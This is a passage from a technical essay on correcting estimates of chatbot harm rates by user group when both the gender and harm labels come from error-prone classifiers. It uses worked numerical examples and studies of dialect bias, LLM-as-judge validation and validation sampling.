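In the previous section's examples, every harm label was correct. When some are wrong, the two-label correction works only if the labeller errs equally often for women and men (the second condition) and the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the group classifier's mistakes about the same users (the third condition). Either condition can fail even if the group classifier errs equally often on harmed and unharmed people.

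### More false alarms for one group

In this version of the example, the company knows everyone's gender. As before, 2% of the 40,000 women and 1% of the 60,000 men come to harm. The harm labeller catches 90% of harmed users in both groups, but it wrongly flags 0.8% of unharmed women and 0.3% of unharmed men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 720 | 540 |
| Falsely flagged | 314 | 178 |
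| Measured harm rate | 2.58% | 1.20% |

The ratio of the measured rates is 2.2, close to the true ratio of 2, but this is partly luck. False positives normally pull the ratio towards one, and a false-positive rate of 0.5% in both groups would have given 1.6. Here, the extra false positives among women push the ratio back up.

An analyst who validates the labeller on a random sample of all users will find a false-positive rate of about 0.5%, because the sample mixes the two groups. The correction then gives (0.0258 − 0.005) / 0.895 = 2.33% for women and 0.78% for men, a ratio of 3.0. Subtracting half a percentage point removes too little from the women's rate and too much from the men's. With each group's own false-positive rate, the formula would return exactly 2% and 1%.

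If harm were equally common in both groups, at 1%, the same labeller would produce a raw ratio of 1.4 and a corrected one of 1.7. In the original example, if the two false-positive rates were swapped so that men had more false alarms, the raw ratio would be 1.2 and the corrected one 1.4, a small improvement.

The labeller's sensitivity can also differ between groups, which distorts the ratio of their harm rates. Suppose women are harmed at twice the rate of men, and the labeller raises no false alarms but catches 90% of harmed women and 60% of harmed men. The measured ratio of women's harm rate to men's is then 3 instead of 2. Correcting with one overall sensitivity leaves the ratio at 3, because it divides both rates by the same number.

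Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a formula that covers both kinds of error. For group j, let p be the true harm rate, α the labeller's false-positive rate and β the share of harms it misses. The measured rate exceeds the true one by

bⱼ = αⱼ(1 − pⱼ) − βⱼpⱼ

and the measured difference between groups a and c exceeds the true difference by bₐ − b_c. In the example, b is 0.58 points for women (0.8% × 0.98 − 10% × 0.02) and 0.20 points for men, so the measured difference is 1.39 points instead of 1. The algebra is old, as Crayton points out, and goes back to work on misclassified tables in the 1950s.

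If 1% of a group's users come to harm, a false positive rate half a percentage point higher raises the group's measured harm rate by about as much as missing half of all harms lowers it. A labeller's overall accuracy is almost no help in detecting a difference that small.

Such a gap can matter even when it is close to zero. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* (2008) gives examples in which nearly equal error rates exaggerate an association that exactly equal rates would have weakened. The paper recommends against assuming exact equality unless it follows logically from the facts of the situation. Exact equality would rarely follow for a labeller that reads what people wrote.

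### Do harm labellers err more for some groups?

The evidence on dialect is old and fairly strong. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias the same year in classifiers trained on five sets of labelled tweets.

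Newer filters' error rates still vary by dialect, though not always in the same direction. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. They used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 prompts in five varieties of English, keeping the content the same. The table shows how often NSFW-T, an open-source filter from 2022, flagged harmless prompts, and how often OpenAI's moderation service caught harmful ones.

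| Variety of English | NSFW-T: harmless prompts flagged | OpenAI: harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

If 1% of prompts were harmful in every group, NSFW-T would flag about 16% of prompts in standard English and 33% in African American English. But the OpenAI service would make speakers of African American English look slightly safer than they are. So an analyst can't assume that a labeller exaggerates harm in a minority group, or even that it errs in the same direction for every dialect.

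Unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the false alarms. When Kim and colleagues added random typos that moved the text about as far from standard English as the dialect did, by one numerical measure, NSFW-T's false-positive rate hardly changed. The study's main weakness is that a model wrote the dialect prompts and no native speakers checked them. The prompts are also image requests, which are little like long chatbot conversations.

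A company that trains its own filter may be able to greatly reduce the gap in false-positive rates between dialects and standard English by adding a little dialect to the training data. For a filter trained only on standard English, the gap averaged 11 percentage points. When 1% of the training examples were in dialect, it fell to about 0.1 points. The dialect was machine-written, however, and real speech would presumably be harder to learn.

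*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found that language models judging whole responses were fairly reliable on overt harms such as violence, but unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance. The language and style of a text could also affect their judgments.

The second condition can fail even if the labeller has no bias about gender, because its errors may depend on subject matter. Suppose it flags as harmed 1.2% of unharmed users who mainly discuss personal matters and none of those who mainly discuss technical ones. If two-thirds of the unharmed women and a quarter of the unharmed men mainly discuss personal matters, the false-positive rates are 0.8% for women and 0.3% for men, as in the example above.

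Harm labels are also at risk of error when the harm involves a user's state of mind. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that the best-performing emotion classifiers it tested falsely detected anger and disgust more often in texts with features of African American English. Two models, including GPT-4o-mini, missed joy 3.5 to 4 times as often in these texts as in others. If a definition of harm includes leaving the user distressed or hostile, a labeller with these tendencies would overestimate the harm rate for some groups.

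A company can test for some errors in its harm labels without knowing who was really harmed. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) describes a way to measure how consistently a language model judges the toxicity of a statement written in several dialects. A company could similarly rewrite a set of conversations in other dialects and count how many harm labels change. This would find only errors caused by wording and would miss those caused by subject matter, because rewriting a conversation this way doesn't change its topic.

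Human labels, which usually serve as the truth in a validation sample, can have the same bias. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes an experiment in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning its author's probable dialect. It also cites 2022 research in which annotators who held more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A correction based on such annotations would make the harm rates match the annotators' biased judgments.

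Even random mistakes by annotators can matter. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the labels in several test datasets, then measured how well a fixed model's predicted probabilities matched the altered labels (*Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, 2023). In every dataset, the flips changed the result by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest.

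### A separate correction for each condition

In principle, using a separate error rate for each group would solve the problem of harm labels being less accurate for some groups than others. Crayton's data provide a practical test of this approach. The test is easier than one with groups of people because its groups are prompts, and we always know which prompt a model received.

Six language models answered questions about 180 invented cities, films and scientists. A neutral follow-up message then asked the model to reconsider, while another insisted that the thing existed and asked for a direct answer. An automatic scorer used fixed rules, and a language model for ambiguous cases, to label whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented thing.

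In a balanced check of 288 responses across six conditions, the scorer did well overall (F1 = 0.916), but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% (1 of 38 responses) in one condition to 33.3% (7 of 21) in another. The variation was not statistically significant (p = 0.105), so the true rates could be equal. Crayton estimates that detecting a gap of ten percentage points would take about 290 true negatives per condition. Detecting the half-point gap in the gender example would take thousands.

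Crayton then applied the Rogan-Gladen correction separately to the neutral and insistent conditions. Two other language models, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M3, also rated every response on 300 matched cases.

| Source of the estimate | Neutral | Insistent | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scorer | 39.7% | 51.0% | +11.3 |
| Scorer, corrected for each condition | 37.2% | 40.3% | +3.2 |
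| Mistral's ratings | 40.0% | 47.0% | +7.0 |
| MiniMax's ratings | | | +10.7 |

The corrected difference has a 95% interval from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so the effect could be large in either direction. Crayton describes the corrected figure as close to Mistral's, but it is 3.8 points away, only slightly closer than the uncorrected figure, which is 4.3 points away. MiniMax's ratings agree almost perfectly with the uncorrected scorer. Neither rater is human, so we can't tell from these data which figure is right.

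The corrected difference is unstable because the check was small. The specificity for the insistent condition is estimated from 28 responses, five of which were false positives. With four false positives, the corrected difference would have been 5.6 points instead of 3.2.

Crayton prefers to have a better rater label the same questions under both prompts. In another comparison, this reduced an apparent effect of 9.3 points to 2.3, with an interval that included zero. The matched version of this design isn't possible for user groups, because the same person can't hold the same conversation once as a woman and once as a man.

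When a company screens logs with a simple filter and sends doubtful cases to a stronger model, two groups' error rates can differ even if each stage errs equally often for both, because more of one group's conversations may go to the stage that errs more. In a sample chosen to be difficult, Crayton's mixed scorer had an F1 score of 0.76 on the responses that the rules handled alone and 0.55 on those that went to the language model, although the latter were probably harder.

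### Errors that occur together

In epidemiology, dependent errors often come from collecting two facts in the same way. If people report their past medicines and illnesses in one telephone interview, someone with a poor memory may get both wrong. The mistakes then occur in the same people, even if sick and healthy people remember equally well.

Kristensen showed in *Bias from Nondifferential but Dependent Misclassification of Exposure and Outcome* (1992) that such errors can exaggerate an association or create one where none exists, an exception to the familiar rule that nondifferential errors weaken associations. In *Results on differential and dependent measurement error* (2012), VanderWeele and Hernán treat dependence and differential error as separate properties, which gives four combinations, and use causal diagrams to work out when the direction of an effect can still be inferred under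 each.

The following example has dependent errors but satisfies the first two conditions. 1% of women and 1% of men are harmed, so the true ratio is 1. The harm labeller flags every harmed user and falsely flags 0.5% of unharmed users in each group. The group classifier again labels 50% of women and 8% of men as women, whether or not they were harmed. But among the falsely flagged users, it labels 70% of the women and 40% of the men as women.

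| | Women | Men | Labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed and flagged | 400 | 600 | 200 + 48 |
| Unharmed but flagged | 198 | 297 | 139 + 119 |
| All flagged users | 598 | 897 | 505 |

The analyst sees 505 flagged users among the 24,800 labelled as women, or 2.04%, and 990 among the 75,200 labelled as men, or 1.32%. The raw ratio is 1.55. Correcting the group labels gives

flagged women = (505.4 − 0.08 × 1,495) / 0.42 = 919

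which leaves 576 flagged men. These are 2.30% of all women and 0.96% of all men. Correcting the harm labels as well brings the rates to 1.81% and 0.46%, a ratio of 3.9. Women appear to come to harm almost four times as often as men, when there is no difference at all.

Validating each label separately would not reveal the mistake, because the group classifier's overall error rates are exactly right, and so are the harm labeller's error rates in each group. To find it, the analyst has to check how the group classifier performs on the harm labeller's false alarms, which make up half a percent of unharmed users.

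A short formula explains the size of the effect. The covariance of two labels is the share of users who have both, minus the share expected if the labels were unrelated. When the first two conditions hold,

observed covariance = J_group × J_harm × true covariance + average covariance of the errors

Harm is unrelated to gender in the example, so the true covariance is zero. The last term is 0.135 percentage points, or 135 additional people in 100,000 who have both labels. The correction assumes that this term is zero, so it treats the 135 as a weakened measurement of a real association and divides it by 0.42 × 0.995, which gives about 322.

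Dependent errors can also push the estimate in the other direction. A labeller that looks for dangerous technical requests might falsely flag mostly conversations that the classifier associates with men. If the classifier classified only 30% of falsely flagged women and 2% of falsely flagged men as women, with everything else unchanged, the raw ratio would be 0.80 and the corrected ratio 0.53.

If the analyst knows the direction in which errors in the two labels are correlated, a finding in the opposite direction is more convincing. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* (2024) explains VanderWeele and Hernán's result that, under certain conditions, positively correlated errors make an observed negative association stronger evidence of a truly negative effect. For example, suppose the errors tend to put the labels "woman" and "harmed" on the same people, yet people labelled as women have the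 lower harm rate. If error rates are otherwise equal across groups, women must really be harmed less often.

### One model reading one conversation

An analyst can easily create dependent errors by asking a language model to read a conversation and report both the user's probable gender and whether harm occurred. For example, a man might write at length about caring for his sick mother. That text could lead the model both to infer that he is a woman, as the stereotyped guesses described earlier suggest, and to mistake his sadness for harm done by the chatbot.

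Putting both questions in one prompt could make this worse, because the first answer is in the model's context when it generates the second. A model that has classified the user as a woman may be more likely to describe the user as vulnerable.

Giving the gender and harm classifiers different inputs should reduce the dependence between their errors more than giving them different prompts. If a first-name lookup assigns gender and a language model assigns the harm label from a conversation without names, an unusually emotional message can affect only the harm label. Some dependence could remain, since a name and a way of writing can both reflect a person's country or first language. When only conversations are available, the analyst could infer gender from some of a user's conversations and judge harm in others, though the errors could still be related because people tend to return to the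 same subjects.

Using a different model for each label may also reduce the dependence, but two models with similar training can share the same stereotypes, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that the labels are right. Crayton's two raters agreed on 94 of 96 responses in one check, and Crayton notes that they could still share errors. A disagreement between models also doesn't show which one is wrong.

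Comparing similar conversations is another partial remedy. *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* (Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold, 2020) defines independence among people who share the same recorded characteristics. If long, emotional conversations cause both kinds of error, the errors may be close to independent among conversations of similar length and subject. The analyst could then correct each kind separately, as in the earlier example of personal and technical topics.

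### One large matrix instead of two small ones

If the classifier's errors and the labeller's errors remain dependent, two separate confusion matrices are not enough to describe them, however accurately the analyst estimates each matrix. One matrix shows how often the classifier mislabels women and the other shows how often the labeller flags harm where there is none, but neither shows how often both errors happen to the same person.

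The solution is to treat the two labels as one label with four values. Each user belongs to one of four true categories and receives one of four observed labels, so the errors fill a four-by-four table. This is the table for the example with no true difference.

| Observed labels | Harmed women | Unharmed women | Harmed men | Unharmed men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Woman", flagged | 50% | 0.35% | 8% | 0.20% |
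| "Man", flagged | 50% | 0.15% | 92% | 0.30% |
| "Woman", not flagged | 0% | 49.65% | 0% | 7.80% |
| "Man", not flagged | 0% | 49.85% | 0% | 91.70% |

The two-matrix formula fills the same table by multiplying one error rate from each matrix. In the first row, it gives 0.50 × 0.5% = 0.25% for unharmed women and 0.08 × 0.5% = 0.04% for unharmed men. Those entries are too low by 0.10 and 0.16 percentage points. Because almost everyone is unharmed, these small errors turn a true ratio of 1 into an estimate of 3.9. Multiplying the observed shares by the inverse of the full table, as with any confusion matrix, gives a harm rate of 1% for both groups.

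For two groups, the full table requires the 12 error probabilities mentioned earlier. For four ethnic groups, it becomes an eight-by-eight table that requires 56, whereas two separate matrices would require 14 in total.

Medical data show that such dependence occurs in practice. Tang and colleagues studied bacterial vaginosis and trichomoniasis. Among women who had both infections, they estimated that the cheap test for vaginosis caught 47% of cases when the cheap test for trichomoniasis was also correct, but only 21% when that test missed the infection. A model that gives each test a single, separate sensitivity can't represent this difference.

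They also simulated datasets the same size as their study, with dependent and differential errors, keeping the error rates fixed and varying the true association. The table gives typical odds ratios.

| True | Uncorrected | Corrected, assuming conditions 1 to 3 | Corrected, assuming only condition 3 | Corrected with the full table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 2.3 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 2.25 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
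| 6.0 | 7.2 | 13 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The standard correction removed most of the error in the first case and almost none in the second. In the third, it made the estimate far worse, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 20% of the time. An analyst with real data can't tell which case applies because they don't know the true association.

Correcting only one of the two labels can leave a large error in the estimate. Penning de Vries and colleagues used data on 33,007 heart-attack patients, among whom statin users had fewer second heart attacks, with an odds ratio of 0.573. After they added dependent and differential errors to both statin use and second heart attacks, the estimate was 1.120, as if statins did slight harm. Correcting only the outcome gave 0.934, and correcting both variables recovered 0.573.

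When Tang and colleagues calculated the full table's entries directly from the validation sample and inverted it, some of the estimated shares were negative. They got better results from maximum likelihood, which finds the true shares and error rates that best fit the validation sample and the remaining data together. In their simulations, a standard model-selection criterion usually identified which conditions held. But they consider the full table the safest choice whenever the validation sample is large enough, because using it lost little precision even when a simpler model was correct.

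Liu, Afful and colleagues (2022) offer formal tests of whether the errors are nondifferential and independent in *Bias Analysis for Misclassification Errors in both the Response Variable and Covariate*. In their simulations, a correction that ignored dependence could do worse than no correction when the validation sample was relatively small. A test is also most likely to miss the dependence when the sample is small. In the example with no true difference, for instance, 1,000 randomly chosen users would include only about five false alarms.

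## Can a validation matrix be carried over, and how large must it be?

Any confusion matrix has to come from people whose true group and harm status somebody has checked. Checking is expensive, so a company will want to measure the error rates once, on whichever users are easiest to ask, and then apply them to everyone. This is valid only if transport, the fourth of the five conditions, holds.

### When error rates carry over

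A validation matrix remains valid when the shares of the classes change, but not when the mix of people within a class changes, as the example of well-covered names showed.

In the donated ChatGPT histories studied in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, a matrix from the whole study does not carry over to one of its subgroups. The model labelled 8.0% of men in the whole study as women, but only five of the 174 men (2.9%) in the Indian subgroup whose members also donated search and YouTube histories. Women made up 17.9% of that subgroup, while the model labelled 11.8% of its members as women. Correcting the 11.8% with the whole-study matrix gives 8.9%, which is further from the true share than the uncorrected figure. The model recognised women at similar rates in the whole study (50%) and the subgroup (53%), so the error came almost entirely from the five-point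 difference in how often it mislabelled men.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns language models that judge whether AI agents succeeded at a task, gives an exact expression for the drift. Applied to women, it is

sensitivity in the log − sensitivity in the validation sample = Cov(w, s)

Here s is the classifier's sensitivity for a given kind of woman, and w is how many times more common that kind is among women in the log than among women in the validation sample. In the earlier example, women with well-covered names are half as common in the log as in the validation sample (w = 0.5, s = 95%), and the others are twice as common (w = 2, s = 50%). The covariance, taken over the validation sample, is −15 points, which equals the fall in sensitivity from 80% to 65%. A change in the mix of women doesn't affect overall sensitivity if the classifier recognises every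 kind equally well.

Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer doesn't reliably help. If a model recognises 95% of one group of women and 40% of another, and each call is independent, a majority of three calls recognises 99% and 35%. The gap widens because voting makes an error more frequent when the model already makes it more than half the time. If the model recognised 80% of the second group, voting would raise that to 90% and the gap would shrink.

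Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, connect the choice of assumption to whether the class causes the text or the text causes the class. Error rates are likely to be stable when the true class shapes the text, as when people who like a product write a favourable review. If the text instead determines the class, as when readers find a comment toxic because of its words, predictive values (the share of cases with a given classifier score that are truly positive) are more likely to be stable, though this requires a further assumption.

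They simulated both situations with a strong and a weak classifier, and estimated the share of positives in a new dataset under each assumption.

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True share | Assuming stable error rates | Assuming stable predictive values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | Strong | 60% | 60% | 53% |
| Error rates | Weak | 60% | 61% | 24% |
| Predictive values | Strong | 60% | 63% | 58% |
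| Predictive values | Weak | 33% | 98% | 33% |

With the right assumption, even the weak classifier gave good estimates. With the wrong one, it turned 33% into 98%.

For harm rates by group, error rates seem more likely to carry over for the group label than for the harm label. A user's gender comes before anything the user types, so stable error rates are at least a reasonable starting assumption for the group label. Harm is often a judgment about what a conversation contains, which is closer to the toxicity case. A harm labeller may catch most dangerous medical advice but little subtle flattery, in which case its sensitivity will change whenever the proportions of the two change.

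Wu and Resnick also estimated how many comments on news stories were toxic on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in each week of 2022, using about 3,500 comments from August 2021 that crowdworkers had labelled. Whether they assumed stable error rates or stable predictive values changed the estimates far more than sampling error did. Towards the end of the year, Twitter appeared less toxic than Reddit under the first assumption and more toxic under the second. They suggest running two different classifiers and preferring the assumption under which both give similar answers. A more direct check is to label a second sample from the new population and compare its error rates and predictive values with those of the first.

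### Who supplies the true labels

Researchers outside the AI companies mostly depend on paid donors. The donors in Zaman and Garimella's study were younger and more fluent in English than their countries' populations. They had all sent more than ten messages, because the researchers excluded the tenth of users with the fewest. They had also agreed to hand over everything they had ever typed to ChatGPT. Someone whose history contains a breakdown or a humiliating mistake has good reason to refuse, so donors may include too few of the people who came to harm.

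A company could instead look for users who state their gender in a conversation, but few do. In the donated histories, the model that sorted personal information by category put about 1,160 of 1.24 million messages under gender, fewer than one in a thousand. The true number is higher because each message got only one category, so a message that said "as a single mother" may have been counted under family life. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) also notes that real conversations very rarely mention such attributes explicitly.

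Users who state their gender are also unusually easy to classify, like the people with clear profiles in the study by Yang and colleagues. Deleting that statement before running the classifier removes only part of the advantage, because a single mother's other messages, for example, are probably still about her children.

Optional profiles are a third source, but people who fill them in may use the product more than others or want answers tailored to them. If the chatbot can read the profile, it may also respond differently to these users than to those who left it blank. Some entries will be false, such as when a 13-year-old registers as 19.

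The best source for the matrix is a survey of randomly chosen users, but many won't answer, and this can bias the measured rates. In the earlier example, the classifier labels 70% of women and 14% of men as women if they mainly discuss personal matters, and 30% and 2% if they mainly discuss technical ones. Women and men are each split evenly between the two topics, so the overall rates are 50% and 8%. If 20% of users who mainly discuss personal matters answer the survey, but only 10% of those who mainly discuss technical ones do, the rates among respondents are 57% and 10%. Using these rates to correct the observed 24.8% of users labeled as women gives an estimate of 32% women, when the true share is 40%.

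The company can correct this particular error because it knows what the people who didn't answer talk about. It can give each technical respondent twice the weight of a personal one, which restores 50% and 8%. Topic is a sensible first choice for these weights because *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* found that differences in models' answers to high-stakes questions depended mainly on the topic of the preceding conversation, and less on the user's inferred attributes.

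*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), on recalibrating language-model judges for new subjects, lists two requirements for weighting. Cases with the same recorded features must have the same chance of each true label in both populations, and the labelled sample must cover every kind of case in the target population. For example, if the sample contains no users with ten or fewer messages, weighting can't make up for their absence.

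### Can one matrix serve for every model a judge grades?

Researchers who use language models to grade other models' answers are debating the same question. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Rogan-Gladen correction because it stays valid when the validation sample and the test data differ in their share of correct answers. The paper assumes that the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct.

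In their simulation, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. Half of the answers in the test data are correct, and the share in the validation sample varies from 25% to 75%. At 25%, their settings imply these estimates of the true 50%:

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share that the judge accepts | 60% |
| Share correct in the validation sample | 25% |
| Judge's share, minus its average error in the validation sample | 40% |
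| Predictive values from the validation sample | 32% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 50% |

The third method is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which the next section covers.

Another test of the correction used Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous models answered better. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models tested, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time.

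However, neither test checks whether a validation matrix can be carried over from one dataset to another. The simulation keeps the judge's error rates fixed by design. The Chatbot Arena test uses a random tenth of each model's comparisons for validation and the rest for testing, so both sets contain the same mix of cases.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, published by James Fiedler in May 2026, examines what happens when the error rates do change. Fiedler considers an analyst who validates a judge on one model's answers and reuses the matrix to compare that model with another. If model B supplied the matrix, the bias in model A's corrected accuracy is

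(θ × ΔJ − ΔSp) / J

where θ is A's true accuracy, ΔJ and ΔSp are the differences in J and specificity between the judge's grading of A and of B, and J is the value for B. In a simulation with a true gap of five points and a J of 0.3 for one model, the shared correction did worse than no correction once J for the other model had reached 0.6.

Fiedler then used real exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered them, and the judge saw their reasoning without the final answer. The answer key supplied the truth. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and a matrix based on Qwen's answers:

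| Subject | True | Raw | Shared matrix | Separate matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 |

The shared matrix did worse than no correction in all four subjects, and did so again with a second judge. This happens because, when both models share a matrix, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J, so the correction enlarges the raw gap even when it is in the wrong direction. For biology, the 95% interval ran from −49 to −19 points, so an analyst would have been confident that the better model was much worse.

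Separate matrices avoid that mistake but give very wide intervals, from −64 to +53 points for biology. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's good biology reasoning from bad, with a J of 0.09.

Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models. This check would have shown a clear difference for biology, but not for the other three subjects, where the interval for the difference included zero. In engineering, Mistral's specificity was clearly lower for Gemma (64%) than for Qwen (80%), but its slightly higher sensitivity for Gemma partly offset this in J. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is therefore safer. Either check requires labels for both models, which removes much of the saving expected from sharing a matrix.

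I think Fiedler has the stronger argument on the practical question. Lee and colleagues' algebra is correct, but the assumption behind it failed on ordinary data. J was higher for Qwen than for Gemma in all eight combinations of subject and judge, although only the biology differences were clear when taken individually. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style may affect a judge, and suggest estimating separate matrices for, say, short and long responses.

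Applying one harm matrix to both women and men assumes that the classifier's error rates carry over from one group to the other. Applying one matrix to both Gemma and Qwen requires the same transport assumption. A larger validation sample would narrow the interval but would not remove this assumption, as Crayton points out about the comparison of neutral and insistent prompts.

### Pinterest's solution

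The most reliable way to satisfy the transport condition is to draw the validation sample from the population being measured. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this for its daily estimates of the share of views that went to content that breaks a given policy.

Pinterest samples items with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score from its safety models. It adds a small constant to the score so that every item has some chance of selection. A language model labels the sample, and the estimate weights each item to offset its extra chance of selection. In production, this raised the share of violating items in the sample 6 to 11 times compared with sampling by views alone.

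Human reviewers then check a random part of the same sample. Dobi and colleagues insist on this because the labeller's errors may be related to how many people see an item. For example, if a tenth of items receive 70% of views, and the labeller's false-positive rate is 0.5% for those items and 0.1% for the rest, the average rate is 0.14% over items but 0.38% over views. The correction needs the average over views, but a validation set that ignores views would give the average over items.

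Pinterest doesn't always apply the correction. It normally publishes the uncorrected figure and corrects it when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is supposed to detect. For rare violations the relative error is roughly

false-positive rate / true prevalence − share of violations missed

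For the example near the start (prevalence and false-positive rate both 0.1%, sensitivity 90%), this gives the 90% overstatement. If the classifier missed half of the violations instead of a tenth, the measured rate would be 50% too high. With sensitivity back at 90%, a false-positive rate of 1% would make the measured rate almost eleven times the true one.

By Pinterest's rule, the harm labeller in the base example needs correcting, because its false-positive rate of 0.5% is well over a tenth of the 1.7% of users it flags. For a harm measured at 0.1%, an analyst could skip the correction only if the false-positive rate were below 0.01%. To establish that, the analyst would need about 30,000 harmless cases with no false positives. The rule suits a single rate followed over time, but it is too lenient for comparing groups, because a small difference between two groups' false-positive rates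 can matter more than the level of those rates.

### Users and conversations

Pinterest counts views, but a comparison of women and men usually counts people. Dobi and colleagues leave a per-user measure, the share of users who saw at least one violation, to future work. They suggest sampling users first and then sampling each user's views.

The distinction also affects the margin of error. Suppose a validation sample has 1,000 conversations, ten from each of 100 women, and the classifier assigns one gender per user. If it misclassifies a woman as a man, all ten of her conversations carry the same error. The sample therefore has only 100 independent cases, and a recognition rate of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. An analyst who treated the conversations as independent would report 1.6 points.

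If the classifier makes a new guess for each conversation, its errors for the same user are still correlated, because a user tends to return to the same subjects. With k conversations per user and a correlation of ρ between the errors in any two conversations from the same user, n conversations carry about as much information as n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 conversations, with 10 per user, are equivalent to about 182 independent ones.

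A bootstrap handles this automatically if it resamples users and keeps all of each user's conversations together. Zaman and Garimella resample whole participants this way when they estimate how personal information builds up over a history. Fiedler's general rule is to resample whatever unit the study's design treats as independent.

A harm rate per conversation also needs a different matrix from a harm rate per user. Suppose half of the women hold 50 conversations each and the other half hold five each, and the classifier correctly classifies 40% of the first group as women and 60% of the second. Its sensitivity is then 50% over women but 42% over women's conversations.

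Users with short histories may need a separate matrix. In the donated histories, the amount of text barely affected how often the model correctly classified women, but it had a large effect for age. The model correctly classified 52% of users aged 18 to 24 from the first quarter of their messages and 69% from the whole history. For those aged 25 to 34, the rate fell from 57% to 51%. An analyst who applied the 69% rate to users with only a quarter as much text would estimate about three young users for every four actual ones, ignoring older users misclassified as young. Even the first-quarter figures come from people who went on to write much more, so they may be a poor guide to someone who used the chatbot only twice.

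### How many people to validate

If errors in the group label are linked to harm, the analyst needs the classifier's recognition rate among harmed women specifically. At a harm rate of 2%, 1,000 randomly chosen women include about 20 who came to harm. The number needed to measure a rate near 50% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, is

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384

To find 384 harmed women by random sampling, the company would have to validate 19,200 women. Since women are 40% of users in the base example and the company doesn't know which users are women, it would have to validate 48,000 users. For a harm that affects 0.1% of women, it would need to validate 960,000 users.

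Even a margin of error of five percentage points leaves the corrected ratio of harm rates quite uncertain. In the base example with correct harm labels, the classifier recognises 50% of harmed women, and the corrected ratio is 2. If the validation estimate were 55% instead, the corrected ratio would be 1.6, and if it were 45%, the ratio would be 2.8. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many people.

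A company can validate far fewer users if it oversamples those whom the harm labeller flags. The labeller with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 99.5% flags 1,725 of the 100,000 users, including 704 harmed women. About 940 randomly chosen flagged users would therefore include 384 harmed women. Simple random sampling of all users would require about 50 times as many users to find the same number.

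The same 940 would include about 270 false alarms, enough to check whether the group classifier behaves differently on them, which a random sample of 1,000 users can't show. We could also use the 940 to estimate the labeller's overall false-positive rate to within about 0.05 points, because the log already records how many users the labeller flagged and the sample shows what share of those flags were wrong.

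The analyst has to know each user's chance of selection and weight each result by the inverse of that chance. Suppose the company validates half of the flagged users and one in a hundred of the others. Among the harmed users in this sample, about 616 are flagged and two are not. Without weights, sensitivity would appear to be above 99% and specificity 80%. Counting each flagged user twice and each unflagged user a hundred times recovers the true values of 88% and 99.5%, apart from sampling error. For this reason, Wu and Resnick warn against reading error rates directly from an oversampled set.

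Validating only flagged users would take even less work, but it would give no information about the harm the labeller misses. It could also give the wrong recognition rate for harmed women. If the classifier recognises 54% of the harmed women whom the labeller flags and 21% of those it misses, the overall rate is 50%, but a sample of flagged users would give an estimate of 54%.

Missed cases are hard to find because they are rare. In the base example, 168 of the 98,275 unflagged users were harmed. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged users would include fewer than two of them on average, and each one found would add about 98 people to the estimated number harmed. It is quite possible to find none or to find four, so the estimated total could be anywhere from about 1,230 to 1,620 when the truth is 1,400. A sample of 10,000 would include about 17 missed cases, about ten of them women, which is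 enough for a rough count of missed harm but far too few to estimate a recognition rate.

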